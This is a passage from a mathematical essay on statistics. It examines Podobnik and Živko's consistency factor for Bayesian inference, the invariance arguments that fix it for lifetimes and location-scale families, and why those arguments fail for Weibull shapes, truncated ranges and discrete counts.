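Finally, the integral $\eta(x)$ must be finite for the density to exist. For decays, this excludes a constant factor, which makes the integral infinite after one decay. It also excludes a clock reading of exactly zero, because the likelihood is then $1/\tau$, and multiplying it by any power of $\tau$ gives an infinite integral over all positive lifetimes.

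### Counts, and how much the theorem leaves open

The proof also holds for a discrete datum, with the probability $p(x\mid\theta)$ in place of the density $f(x\mid\theta)$. If the datum is the colour of one ball from the urn, the density for the white fraction $\theta$ is proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,\theta$ after a white ball and to $\pi(\theta)(1-\theta)$ after a red one. A person whose density after a white ball would be $3\theta^2$ therefore has a factor $\pi(\theta)$ proportional to $\theta$, so their density after a red ball must be $6\theta(1-\theta)$.

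Podobnik and Živko concede that the justification is weaker for counts. Their continuity requirement needs a continuous range of possible states of knowledge, but after one draw there are only two, white and red. The proof of Cox's theorem then lacks a premise, so it no longer gives a reason to think that Bayes' theorem is the only consistent way to revise. They conclude that nothing then explicitly obliges anyone to follow the Consistency Theorem. Halpern exploited the same gap between a few actual statements and a continuum of plausibilities, and one can answer both objections by insisting on one rule for all problems.

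For continuous and discrete data alike, the theorem gives the form of the inference and leaves the factor open. Any positive function will do, as long as $\eta(x)$ is finite. In the lifetime problem, every factor $\tau^{-r}$ with $r>0$ passes, and the density after one decay at time $t$ is

$$f(\tau\mid t)=\frac{t^{\,r}}{\Gamma(r)}\,\tau^{-r-1}e^{-t/\tau},$$

where the gamma function $\Gamma(r)$ only sets the area to one. The choice makes a large difference to the answer. The probability that the lifetime is more than ten times the observed decay time is 35% for $r=\tfrac12$, 9.5% for $r=1$ and 0.5% for $r=2$. All three physicists meet IIIa perfectly. Podobnik and Živko end up with $r=1$, but they need the symmetry between clocks to get there.

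### Is the factor a prior?

The formula looks just like Bayes' theorem with $\pi(\theta)$ in place of the prior. Podobnik and Živko insist that this resemblance is misleading and has caused long confusion in statistics. In their view, the factor is only a coefficient of proportionality between a density and a likelihood. It need not have a finite area, and it has no definite size, because multiplying it by a constant multiplies $\eta(x)$ by the same constant and leaves the ratio unchanged. In a short conference paper, *Towards Reconciliation between Bayesian and Frequentist Reasoning*, they rule out any probabilistic inference from the factor alone, so it cannot support a statement about the parameter before there are data.

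The 2008 paper supports the denial by supposing that a prior density $f(\theta)$ exists. Bayes' theorem would then make the density after one datum proportional to $f(\theta)\,f(x\mid\theta)$, while the Consistency Theorem makes it proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,f(x\mid\theta)$, so $f(\theta)$ would have to equal $\pi(\theta)$ times a constant. If the area under $\pi$ is infinite, no constant multiple of $\pi$ has area one, as a density must. Podobnik and Živko conclude that in this case neither a prior nor a joint distribution of parameter and data exists, although the distribution of each given the other does.

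The argument is valid, but it shows only that the factor is not a *proper* prior. People who use improper priors already accept that, and they don't care about constant multipliers. The factor also changes like a density when one relabels the parameter. Since $f(\theta\mid x)$ obeys the density rule, the factor for a new parameter $\lambda$ must be $\pi(\theta)\,|d\theta/d\lambda|$, again up to a constant.

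Some statisticians have built these features into the definition of a probability law. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) defines a law as a whole class of measures, or weightings of the possible values, that differ only by a positive constant. Total weight may be infinite, but conditional probabilities are ordinary numbers:

$$\nu(A\mid B)=\frac{\mu(A\text{ and }B)}{\mu(B)}\qquad\text{whenever } 0<\mu(B)<\infty,$$

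where $\mu$ is any measure in the class. The constant cancels, much as it does in $\pi(\theta)/\eta(x)$. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who made conditional probability the basic notion. His structure theorem, which *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) relies on, states that every consistent family of such conditional probabilities comes from a single measure of this kind. The measure has to be σ-finite, which means that one can cut the range of values into a countable number of pieces of finite weight. On this reading, as *Conditional probability and improper priors* (2020) puts it, "All probabilities are conditional probabilities."

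*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) reaches the same end another way, by letting the total probability be infinite. Conditional distributions are still proper if the conditioning quantity is σ-finite, which covers the condition that $\eta(x)$ be finite. With weight $1/\tau$ on the lifetime, a decay time $t$ gets weight $\eta(t)=1/t$, which is finite over any interval that stays away from zero and infinity. With constant weight on the lifetime, every decay time gets infinite weight, so one decay yields no posterior.

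The infinite area and the free constant therefore don't distinguish a consistency factor from an improper prior, but the ban on statements before the data does. With weight $1/\tau$, a follower of Rényi will say before any data that if the lifetime is between 1 and 100 microseconds, it is below 10 with probability one half. Podobnik and Živko refuse to make any such statement until a particle has decayed, even when they know limits for the lifetime. They also reject Rényi's axioms because, they argue, these do not lead to unique conditional densities.

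Someone who refuses to assign a prior to $\theta$ must also refuse to assign a probability to the first draw. Take the urn with a constant factor, so that the density is $2\theta$ after a white ball and $2(1-\theta)$ after a red one. If a person gives any probability $w$ to drawing white first, the rules of probability yield the density $2w\theta+2(1-w)(1-\theta)$ for $\theta$ before the draw. Bayes' theorem leads from this density to the two posteriors only if $w=\tfrac12$, which makes the density uniform. So anyone who holds these posteriors and will bet on the first colour has Bayes's uniform prior, even if they don't call it a prior. The only way to avoid it is to have no probability for the first draw. This fits Podobnik and Živko's view of ignorance, but it is a lot to ask of someone who will have definite odds for the second draw.

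The dispute doesn't affect any numerical result after the first datum. A physicist who calls $1/\tau$ a factor and one who calls it an improper prior get the same density for the lifetime after every decay.

### Two experiments on one parameter

There is one more difference, and it causes trouble for the factor. A prior describes what a person knows about the parameter, so it stays the same whichever experiment comes first. As a result, ordinary Bayesian revision gives the same posterior in either order, and *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) points out that the experiments need to be independent but not identical. A consistency factor, according to Podobnik and Živko, depends on the only relevant thing the physicist knows before the first datum, the form of the sampling distribution. (This also puts it at odds with the likelihood principle, the rule that data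 bear on a parameter only through the likelihood.)

Their theorem covers two data from the *same* sampling distribution, but the algebra also works when the second datum $y$ comes from a different experiment, with sampling distribution $g(y\mid\theta)$. If the order of the data must not matter, $f(\theta\mid x)/f(x\mid\theta)$ is proportional to $f(\theta\mid y)/g(y\mid\theta)$, and by the same reasoning as before both must be proportional to one function of $\theta$. Under IIIa, then, all experiments on a parameter must share a common factor, whereas a factor that depends on the sampling distribution will generally differ between experiments.

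For example, suppose one meter shows a voltage $v$ plus random noise, and another shows $v+v^3$ plus noise. The unknown quantity, $v$ for the first meter and $v+v^3$ for the second, only shifts the distribution of the readings, and for such parameters Podobnik and Živko arrive at a constant factor. But a factor that is constant in $v+v^3$ becomes $1+3v^2$ when expressed in terms of $v$. A physicist who starts with the first meter and then updates on the second by Bayes' theorem therefore gets the product of the two likelihoods, while one who starts with the second meter gets that product times $1+3v^2$. Their odds of $v=2$ against $v=0$ differ by a factor of 13, although both have the same two readings and have followed the theory at every step.

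Podobnik and Živko could answer that a physicist who plans to use both meters knows something different from one who has a single meter, and should treat the two readings as one datum. But the pair lacks the symmetry that fixed the factor, so the physicist with two meters would have no starting point.

Users of formal rules for priors have the same problem. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) describes it for priors computed from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameter. The rule generally gives different priors for two experiments of different form, and the final posterior depends on which experiment the analyst takes first. Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman raised the same concern in 1996. The 2013 paper attributes the problem to Bayesian updating and proposes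 to modify it. Podobnik and Živko cannot use that remedy, because their proof uses Bayes' theorem to bring in the second datum. Their position is safest when all the data come from one family of sampling distributions, as when the physicist times repeated decays with the same kind of clock.

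## How a continuous group fixes the factor

Desideratum IIIa barely restricts the consistency factor. Podobnik and Živko use IIIc, which requires equal plausibilities for equal states of knowledge, to narrow the choice. They apply it to people who face the same problem under different labels, like the two physicists with their clocks.

### One factor for two observers

Suppose one observer records a datum $x$ and uses a parameter $\theta$, while a second records $x'=g_a(x)$ and uses $\theta'=\bar g_a(\theta)$, where $a$ labels a member of a transformation group. Before the first datum, each knows only the formula for the sampling distribution, the range of possible data and the range of possible parameter values. Podobnik and Živko require all three to be the same for both observers. If they are, the observers have the same information, so by IIIc they must use the same factor $\pi$ and therefore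 the same normalizing function $\eta$.

Their conclusions then have to match. The first observer's density is $\pi(\theta)f(x\mid\theta)/\eta(x)$, and the second's is the same expression with primes. The rule for changing labels connects the two, both for the data and for the parameter:

$$f(x\mid\theta)=f(x'\mid\theta')\,|g_a'(x)|,\qquad f(\theta\mid x)=f(\theta'\mid x')\,|\bar g_a'(\theta)|.$$

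After substituting the two densities and cancelling the likelihood, we get

$$\frac{\pi(\bar g_a(\theta))\,|\bar g_a'(\theta)|}{\pi(\theta)}=\frac{\eta(g_a(x))\,|g_a'(x)|}{\eta(x)}.$$

The left side does not contain $x$ and the right side does not contain $\theta$, so both must equal a number $k(a)$ that depends only on the relabelling. This gives

$$k(a)\,\pi(\theta)=\pi(\bar g_a(\theta))\,|\bar g_a'(\theta)|,$$

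a functional equation, meaning an equation whose unknown is a function. The number $k(a)$ need not be 1, because a factor has no definite size and the two observers may use different multiples of it.

### Shifts and changes of unit

Take someone who measures a position with an instrument whose noise has a known shape and width. The reading $x$ has density $\phi(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the true position. A second observer whose ruler has its zero mark elsewhere adds $b$ to both $x$ and $\mu$. The derivative is 1, so the functional equation becomes $\pi(\mu+b)=k(b)\,\pi(\mu)$. Differentiating by $b$ and then setting $b=0$ gives $\pi'(\mu)=k'(0)\,\pi(\mu)$, and therefore

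$$\pi(\mu)=e^{-q\mu},\qquad q=-k'(0).$$

For the two clocks, the second physicist multiplies both $t$ and $\tau$ by $a$. The equation is $a\,\pi(a\tau)=k(a)\,\pi(\tau)$, and the same steps give $\pi(\tau)=\tau^{-r}$ for some constant $r$.

These two results are the same result on different scales. A change of clock speed adds $\ln a$ to both $\ln t$ and $\ln\tau$, so on a logarithmic scale the lifetime is a location parameter and its factor is $e^{-q\ln\tau}=\tau^{-q}$. Converting from $\ln\tau$ to $\tau$ multiplies this factor by the derivative $1/\tau$, so $r=q+1$.

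The group alone does not determine $q$. The three physicists of the last section, with $r=\tfrac12$, 1 and 2, all satisfy the equation. They assign different probabilities to the lifetime exceeding ten times the decay time, but the ratio of the two times has no unit, so each physicist's probability is the same on every clock.

The freedom can produce odd results. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the factor $e^{-q\mu}$ moves the centre of the posterior from $x$ to $x-q\sigma^2$. With $q=1/\sigma$, the observer would conclude from any reading that the true position is below the reading with probability 0.84. Moving the zero mark doesn't reveal a problem, because everyone would make the same adjustment.

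If the noise is symmetric, reflection fixes $q=0$. An observer who exchanges left and right replaces $x$ by $-x$ and $\mu$ by $-\mu$, and has the same problem. The functional equation then gives $\pi(-\mu)=c\,\pi(\mu)$ for some constant $c$. Applying it twice gives $c^2=1$, and since $\pi$ is positive, $c=1$. So $\pi(-\mu)=\pi(\mu)$, which $e^{-q\mu}$ satisfies only for $q=0$. This argument doesn't work for the lifetime, because the logarithm of a decay time has a skewed distribution, with a long tail toward short times, and its mirror image is a different distribution.

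The statistician John Hartigan studied the same equation for priors in 1964, under the name "relative invariance". According to Podobnik and Živko, Hartigan and several later authors believed that it was too weak to determine a prior. The equation is indeed too weak by itself, and finding $q$ requires a further argument.

### What happens when the width is unknown too

Podobnik and Živko find $q$ by considering an observer who knows neither the position nor the width of the noise. The density of a reading is then

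$$f(x\mid\mu,\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

which statisticians call a location-scale family. Observers may now differ both in their zero mark and in their unit of length. The relabelling takes $x$ to $ax+b$, $\mu$ to $a\mu+b$ and $\sigma$ to $a\sigma$. It stretches both parameters by $a$, so a factor $a^2$ takes the place of the derivative:

$$a^2\,\pi(a\mu+b,\,a\sigma)=k(a,b)\,\pi(\mu,\sigma).$$

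With $a=1$ this is the equation for shifts, so $\pi(\mu,\sigma)=\Omega(\sigma)\,e^{-c\mu}$ for some function $\Omega$ and constant $c$. A change of unit turns $e^{-c\mu}$ into $e^{-ca\mu}$. No multiplier that depends only on $a$ and $b$ can cancel this change for every $\mu$, so $c$ must be zero. The remaining equation for $\Omega$ has the same form as the one for clocks, and its solutions are powers, so the joint factor is $\sigma^{-m}$ for some $m$.

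The next step needs two different readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, because after a single one the integral over $\sigma$ diverges for every $m$. Let $L(\mu,\sigma)$ be the product of their likelihoods. The observer's joint density is proportional to $\sigma^{-m}L(\mu,\sigma)$. Suppose the instrument's maker now tells the observer the value of $\sigma$. By the product rule, the observer fixes $\sigma$ at this value in the joint density and rescales, which gives a density for $\mu$ proportional to $L(\mu,\sigma)$. A colleague who knew $\sigma$ from the start has a density proportional to $e^{-q\mu}L(\mu,\sigma)$. The two have the same information but acquired it in a different order, so IIIa requires their densities to agree. They agree only if $e^{-q\mu}$ is constant, so $q=0$ and $r=1$.

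If the maker reveals $\mu$ instead, the observer is left with $\sigma^{-m}L$, while a colleague who always knew $\mu$ has $\sigma^{-1}L$. Hence $m=1$ as well, and the three factors are

$$\pi(\mu)=1,\qquad \pi(\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma},\qquad \pi(\mu,\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Requiring $k=1$ throughout would have given $1/\sigma^2$ for the joint factor, which breaks the agreement. Priors that are themselves invariant have this problem.

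For normal noise, the joint factor leads to a simple result. Let $\bar x$ be the average of the two readings and $s$ half the distance between them. Integrating over the unknown $\sigma$ gives

$$f(\mu\mid x_1,x_2)\;\propto\;\left[1+\frac{(\mu-\bar x)^2}{s^2}\right]^{-1}.$$

The probability that the true position lies between the two readings is exactly one half. We can use the same formula to compare two quantities measured with two instruments of unknown accuracy, which statisticians call the Fisher–Behrens problem. If the first instrument gives 10 and 12 and the second gives 7 and 9, the first quantity is larger with probability 0.81. Podobnik and Živko point out that the problem is much harder for methods that do not assign probabilities to parameters, because those methods cannot integrate out the unknown widths.

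The argument for $q=0$ is valid, but applying it to the particle requires letting the width of the distribution of $\ln t$ vary, which the original problem does not do. The exponential law corresponds to one width. The other widths give Weibull distributions, in which the chance of decaying in the next moment rises or falls with the particle's age. The physicist is certain that the particle does not age, but the argument derives their factor from what they would have concluded if they had been unsure of this and had learned it later. IIIa permits this comparison, but anyone who thinks that only the actual state of knowledge matters can leave $q$ as a free constant.

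In 2008 Podobnik and Živko tried to avoid the joint inference. They compared observers who all know the width but express it in different units, such as $\sigma=1$ metre and $\sigma=100$ centimetres. The multiplier in their equation depends on the change of ruler but not on $\sigma$, which leaves only a constant factor. However, the same paper allows anyone who knows $\sigma$ to multiply the factor for $\mu$ by any function of $\sigma$. The factor $e^{-c\mu/\sigma}$ is then allowed for every constant $c$ that keeps the total finite, because $\mu/\sigma$ has no unit and a shift only changes the multiplier. The proof needs the joint inference to rule these factors out.

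### One decay at 5 picoseconds

With $r=1$, one decay at time $t$ gives the density $t\,e^{-t/\tau}/\tau^2$ from the first section, so that

$$P(\tau<\tau_0\mid t)=e^{-t/\tau_0}.$$

Podobnik and Živko take a particle that decays after 5 picoseconds. The probability that its mean lifetime $\tau$ is below 3 picoseconds is $e^{-5/3}=0.189$, and the probability that it is above 8 is $1-e^{-5/8}=0.465$, which leaves 0.346 in between. The posterior density of $\tau$ peaks at 2.5 picoseconds, but its median is 7.2 and its mean is infinite. One decay is strong evidence against very short lifetimes but barely limits how long the lifetime could be.

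With $r=2$, which the comparison of clocks would also allow, the same decay gives a probability of 0.50 below 3 picoseconds and 0.13 above 8. Setting $q=0$ instead of leaving it free therefore makes a large practical difference for a single decay.

### The reduction to a location parameter

Podobnik and Živko show that a one-parameter family with a continuous group that moves every point is a location family after relabeling, so the functional equation doesn't have to be solved again for each new symmetry.

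Let $F(x,\theta)$ be the probability that the datum is at most $x$. Every member of the group can be reached gradually from the relabelling that does nothing, so none of them reverses the order of the data. Since the range is also invariant,

$$F(g_a(x),\bar g_a(\theta))=F(x,\theta).$$

Let $u(x)$ and $v(\theta)$ be the speeds at which the group starts to move $x$ and $\theta$, that is, the derivatives of $g_a(x)$ and $\bar g_a(\theta)$ with respect to $a$ at the relabelling that does nothing. Differentiating the last equation by $a$ gives

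$$u(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}+v(\theta)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}=0.$$

Suppose that $u(x)$ is never zero. Then $v(\theta)$ is never zero either, because otherwise $\partial F/\partial x$, the density of the datum, would vanish everywhere for some $\theta$. We can therefore define new labels

$$z=\int\frac{dx}{u(x)},\qquad \mu=\int\frac{d\theta}{v(\theta)},$$

in which the equation reads $\partial F/\partial z+\partial F/\partial\mu=0$. So $F$ stays the same when $z$ and $\mu$ increase by equal amounts. It can depend only on the difference $z-\mu$, which is what makes $\mu$ a location parameter. For the clocks, $u(t)=t$ and $v(\tau)=\tau$, and the new labels are the logarithms.

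The factor for $\mu$ is constant, so in the original labels

$$\pi(\theta)=\left|\frac{d\mu}{d\theta}\right|=\frac{1}{|v(\theta)|}.$$

The factor is larger where the group moves the parameter more slowly. This gives 1 for shifts and $1/\tau$ for changes of clock speed.

A family with a single parameter cannot have two continuous symmetries that require different factors, because the differential equation fixes the ratio $u(x)/v(\theta)$ in terms of $F$. The family therefore determines both speeds up to a common constant, which cancels from the inference. In their companion paper, Podobnik and Živko state the corresponding result for location families, whose only continuous symmetries of this kind are the shifts.

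The theorem also covers families that look nothing like a shifted curve. One example in the 2005 paper is a datum $x$ between 0 and 1 with density $(\theta+1)x^\theta$, where $\theta>-1$, so that $F=x^{\theta+1}$. Raising $x$ to a power $a$ and dividing $\theta+1$ by $a$ leaves $F$ unchanged and keeps the datum between 0 and 1. The speed of the parameter is proportional to $\theta+1$, so the factor is $1/(\theta+1)$. Relabelling the datum as $z=-\ln(-\ln x)$ and the parameter as $\mu=\ln(\theta+1)$ turns this into a location problem.

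### The Weibull distribution and its fixed point

The proof required the group to move every possible datum. The Weibull distribution shows what happens otherwise. Engineers use it for the lifetimes of components that may wear out. Suppose that its time scale is known and only its shape $\theta$ is not. If $x$ is the time divided by the scale, then

$$F(x,\theta)=1-e^{-x^\theta},\qquad x>0,\ \theta>0.$$

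This family is invariant under a continuous group, although Podobnik and Živko's short conference paper mistakenly gives it as an example of a continuous distribution with no continuous symmetry. If one observer records $x^a$ where another records $x$, and divides the shape by $a$, then $(x^a)^{\theta/a}=x^\theta$ and $F$ is unchanged. Both ranges still run from zero to infinity, and the group has one member for every positive $a$. The power-law example uses the same relabelling of the data.

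The shape of a Weibull distribution cannot be reduced to a location parameter. In the power-law example the datum lay strictly between 0 and 1, and every such number changes when it is raised to a power. A Weibull datum can also be exactly 1, which stays the same. The probability of a datum below 1 is therefore $1-1/e$, or 0.632, for every shape, whereas in a location family (with positive density everywhere) changing the parameter changes the probability below any given point. The longer 2005 paper describes the same problem in terms of the function $F$, which falls as $\theta$ grows for $x<1$ and rises for $x>1$. Podobnik and Živko concluded that consistent inference about the shape is impossible until there are enough data.

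Their later work contains the means to do better. The 2008 version of the theorem claims the reduction only for those data that the group moves, and the companion paper splits the range at the fixed point and treats each side separately. The authors use this for noise with a known centre and an unknown width, where a reading exactly at the centre stays put under every change of unit. The Weibull shape is a problem of the same kind. On a logarithmic scale the datum $\ln x$ has a known centre, zero, and an unknown width $\sigma=1/\theta$. The factor $1/\sigma$ for a width becomes $1/\theta$ for the shape, and a single datum gives

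$$P(\theta>\theta_0\mid x)=\begin{cases}e^{\,1-x^{\theta_0}} & \text{if } x>1,\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-e^{-x^{\theta_0}}}{1-e^{-1}} & \text{if } x<1.\end{cases}$$

For example, if a component lasts twice the known scale, the probability that such components wear out ($\theta > 1$) is 0.37. If it lasts half the scale, the probability is 0.62.

At $x=1$, the integral diverges, so there is no posterior. Podobnik and Živko prove that no factor could avoid this at a fixed point. Two observers who label the shape differently both record 1, so IIIc requires them to assign the same density. The probability that $\theta$ lies below 1 must then equal the probability that it lies below any other positive number, which is impossible for a distribution over the positive numbers. The clock reading of zero, which already had to be excluded for the particle, is another fixed point, since it is the only reading that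 a change of clock speed leaves unchanged.

The companion paper sets fixed points aside because a continuous datum has zero probability of landing exactly on a fixed point. But real instruments round their readings, so a recorded 1.00 stands for a small interval around 1. For very large $\theta$, the Weibull distribution puts almost all its probability inside that interval, so the likelihood tends to 1 and its product with $1/\theta$ still has an infinite integral. A rounded reading can therefore leave the observer without a posterior. Podobnik and Živko could reply that rounding makes the data discrete and destroys the exact symmetry, but then the theory covers recorded measurements only approximately.

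### A family with no symmetry

The gamma distribution with unknown shape $\kappa$ and known scale is a harder case. Its density is

$$f(t\mid\kappa)=\frac{t^{\kappa-1}e^{-t}}{\Gamma(\kappa)},\qquad t>0,\ \kappa>0,$$

with time measured in units of the scale. When $\kappa$ is a whole number, $t$ is the total time for $\kappa$ successive stages, each exponentially distributed with mean 1.

The only relabelling that keeps this form is the one that leaves every label unchanged. If $y=g(t)$ keeps the form, the ratio of a datum's densities for two shapes is the same in both labellings, because the derivative of $g$ cancels. This ratio is proportional to a power of $t$ and must also be proportional to a power of $y$, so $y=Ct^p$ for some constants $C$ and $p$. The term $e^{-t}$ then becomes $\exp[-(y/C)^{1/p}]$, which equals the required $e^{-y}$ only if $C$ and $p$ are both 1.

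There is therefore no second observer to compare with the first under IIIc, and the functional equation reduces to $\pi(\kappa)=\pi(\kappa)$, so any positive factor with a finite normalizing integral is allowed. For example, if a process takes exactly one unit of time, the probability that $\kappa$ is below 1 is 0.19 with a constant factor and 0.48 with the factor $1/\kappa$. Treating the scale as unknown too, which helped with the width of the noise, does not help here. Changes of clock speed connect problems with different scales but the same shape, so the joint factor still contains an arbitrary function of $\kappa$. The datum and the parameter are both continuous here, so continuity alone does not supply the symmetry that the argument needs.

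### A lifetime known to lie between limits

A symmetric formula is not enough either if the parameter's range is not symmetric. Physicists usually know something about a new particle's lifetime before they measure it. It cannot be infinite, or many of these particles would still be around from the Big Bang. If it were a millisecond or so, people would have noticed the particles among the products of cosmic rays in the upper atmosphere. Suppose such arguments limit $\tau$ to between 3 and 8 picoseconds. On a clock that runs five times as fast, the limits are 15 and 40. The two physicists no longer face the same problem, so IIIc does not require them to use the same factor.

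Many textbooks recommend keeping the factor $1/\tau$, cutting off the posterior at the limits and rescaling what is left. Podobnik and Živko reject this recipe as inconsistent. They argue that the comparison of clocks forces $\eta(t)$ to be proportional to $1/t$, whereas the recipe gives

$$\eta(t)=\frac{1}{t}\left(e^{-t/\tau_b}-e^{-t/\tau_a}\right)$$

for a lifetime between $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$. But their derivation treats the normalizing functions of the two physicists as the same function, even though the limits have moved. If the second physicist uses the limits $a\tau_a$ and $a\tau_b$, the contradiction disappears. After a decay at 5 picoseconds, the recipe gives a probability of 0.52 that the lifetime is below 5. On the fast clock, with limits of 15 and 40 and a decay at 25, the probability of a lifetime below 25 is also 0.52.

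With the limits in place, IIIc no longer fixes the factor. A constant factor, cut off in the same way, gives a probability of 0.40 on both clocks, so comparing the clocks gives no reason to prefer either answer.

An argument of the same form as the one for $q=0$ offers a way to choose. Suppose that a physicist first knows no limits, observes the decay at 5 picoseconds, and only then learns that $\tau$ lies between 3 and 8. The probability of a lifetime between 3 and 5 picoseconds was 0.179 and the probability of one between 3 and 8 was 0.346, so the rules of probability require the new probability to be their ratio, 0.52. By IIIa, a physicist who knew the limits beforehand should reach the same result, which is what the textbook recipe gives. Podobnik and Živko could object that this second physicist was never ignorant of the limits, but to fix $q$ they need the same kind of comparison, with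 a colleague who always knew the width $\sigma$.

They conclude that a consistent inference is possible only when the limits hardly matter. They measure this by how much of the posterior without limits falls outside the permitted range. For one decay at 5 picoseconds, 0.189 of it lies below the range and 0.465 above, far too much to neglect. For ten decays that average 5 picoseconds, these fractions shrink to 0.031 and 0.102.

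### The conjecture that nothing else fixes the factor

The results so far show which factors survive certain comparisons, but they do not rule out further comparisons within the desiderata. Podobnik and Živko conjecture that their functional equation is the only one within the desiderata that can determine the factor, and they describe the proof as an open problem. Another equation with different solutions would, in their words, "most seriously jeopardize the consistency of the entire probabilistic approach" to parameters.

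Taken literally, the conjecture is hard to reconcile with their own derivation, since the equation leaves $q$ free and they fix it by matching joint and conditional inferences. More charitably, it could mean that the desiderata impose no constraint that contradicts the factors 1 and $1/\sigma$. Within a single family, the evidence favours this reading, because the symmetry is unique for one parameter and the joint and conditional inferences about $\mu$ and $\sigma$ agree.

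The conjecture fails across families, because invariance gives the two voltage meters of the last section different factors, while desideratum IIIa requires a common one. To keep the conjecture, Podobnik and Živko would have to apply the theory to one family at a time, a restriction that is not in the desiderata.

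## Why the argument fails for counts

The functional equation fixes the form of the factor for the lifetime because clock speeds vary smoothly, which lets us compare the physicist with infinitely many others. Podobnik and Živko (2005) call such an invariance "evidently absent" for counts. Heller and Wang (2006), in *Group invariant inferred distributions via noncommutative probability*, write that the usual group method "clearly" does not apply to discrete data with a continuous parameter. Neither paper gives a proof, but a short one exists.

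### Whole numbers cannot move smoothly

Suppose that a continuous group relabels the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let $g_a(n)$ be the new label of the count $n$, with $g_0(n)=n$. Then $g_a(n)$ must vary continuously with $a$. But it is always a whole number, and it cannot get from 3 to 4 without passing through 3.5, so it must be constant. Therefore $g_a(n)=n$ for every $a$ and every $n$. Harney (2018) gives the same reason in *A Good Measure for Bayesian Inference*, noting that one can shift the parameter by a tiny amount, but no tiny change in a count can compensate for the shift.

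This leaves open whether the parameter could move while the counts stay where they are. Invariance requires $p(g_a(n)\mid\bar g_a(\theta))=p(n\mid\theta)$, and since the counts do not move, this becomes

$$p(n\mid\bar g_a(\theta))=p(n\mid\theta)\qquad\text{for every } n.$$

So $\theta$ and $\bar g_a(\theta)$ give the same distribution of counts. In their 2008 paper, Podobnik and Živko assume that different parameter values always give different distributions, since otherwise no amount of data could distinguish them. Then $\bar g_a(\theta)=\theta$, and the functional equation becomes $k(a)\,\pi(\theta)=\pi(\theta)$, which every positive function satisfies with $k(a)=1$.

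The Weibull distribution also had a datum that stayed fixed, but the group still moved the parameter, which ruled out any posterior after that datum. With counts the parameter stays fixed too, so the comparison imposes no condition.

### The relabellings that remain

The proof rules out only relabellings that one can reach gradually. The binomial family has at least one other, the exchange of "white" and "red", and a comparison of likelihoods shows that there are no more. For two white fractions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

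$$\ln\frac{p(n\mid\theta_1)}{p(n\mid\theta_2)}=n\left[\ln\frac{\theta_1}{1-\theta_1}-\ln\frac{\theta_2}{1-\theta_2}\right]+n_0\ln\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_2}.$$

The binomial coefficient cancels in the log-likelihood ratio for two fractions, leaving a linear function of $n$. If a relabelling $g$ preserves the family, the count $g(n)$ must have the same log-likelihood ratio for the two relabelled fractions as $n$ has for the original ones. That ratio is linear in $g(n)$, and its slope is not zero because the relabelled fractions differ. Therefore $g(n)=\alpha n+\beta$ for constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Only two linear functions map the whole numbers from 0 to $n_0$ onto themselves, namely $n$ and $n_0-n$. The first changes nothing, and the second exchanges the colours, which takes $\theta$ to $1-\theta$.

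The other standard counting experiment records the number of events in a fixed time. If the events are independent and their expected number is $\lambda$, the count follows the Poisson distribution, $p(n\mid\lambda)=\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}/n!$. Its log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ln\frac{p(n\mid\lambda_1)}{p(n\mid\lambda_2)}=n\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}-(\lambda_1-\lambda_2),$$

is linear in $n$ too. But the Poisson counts have a smallest value and no largest one, so a linear function that maps them onto themselves must take 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. The Poisson family therefore has no symmetry at all, like the gamma family with unknown shape, and IIIc gives the physicist nobody to compare with.

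For the urn, exchanging the colours restricts the factor in the same way as reflection did for symmetric noise:

$$\pi(\theta)=\pi(1-\theta).$$

A person may therefore choose any positive function as the prior for fractions between 0 and 1/2, as long as the integrals converge, but must then use its mirror image between 1/2 and 1. Podobnik and Živko explain this as a general feature of discrete groups. Such a group divides the parameter's range into regions, and no member of the group maps a point to a different point in the same region. The prior can therefore be chosen freely within one region, and the symmetry then determines it in the others.

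This freedom strongly affects predictions after a single draw. The symmetric beta priors, $\pi(\theta)=\theta^{c-1}(1-\theta)^{c-1}$ with $c>0$, all meet the condition. After one white ball, the probability that the next ball is white is $(c+1)/(2c+1)$. That is 0.52 for $c=10$, 0.67 for $c=1$, 0.75 for $c=\tfrac12$ and 0.99 for $c=0.01$. A suitable choice of $c$ gives any probability between 1/2 and 1.

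### Measurements rounded to whole units

Every instrument records a limited number of digits, so the difficulty extends beyond urns. Suppose someone measures a position $\mu$ with symmetric noise and writes down the reading to the nearest millimetre. The probability of recording $n$ is

$$p(n\mid\mu)=\int_{n-1/2}^{n+1/2}\phi(x-\mu)\,dx.$$

Moving the zero mark by a whole number of millimetres preserves this formula, because it adds the same whole number to $n$ and $\mu$. Moving it by 0.3 mm does not, because some readings then round to a different mark. The functional equation therefore holds only for whole steps, $\pi(\mu+1)=k\,\pi(\mu)$, and its solutions are

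$$\pi(\mu)=e^{-q\mu}\,w(\mu),$$

where $w$ is any positive function that repeats itself every millimetre. Reflection gives $q=0$ and $w(-\mu)=w(\mu)$, but leaves $w$ free over half a millimetre. (With skewed noise $q$ stays free as well, because the argument that set it to zero used arbitrary changes of unit, and these do not preserve the rounding.)

Suppose the noise is negligible and the recorded value is 5. The true position then lies between 4.5 and 5.5. The probability that it is within a quarter of a millimetre of 5 is 0.50 if $w$ is constant, 0.79 if $w(\mu)=1+0.9\cos 2\pi\mu$, and 0.21 if $w(\mu)=1-0.9\cos 2\pi\mu$. Shifting the zero mark by whole millimetres gives no reason to prefer any of these answers.

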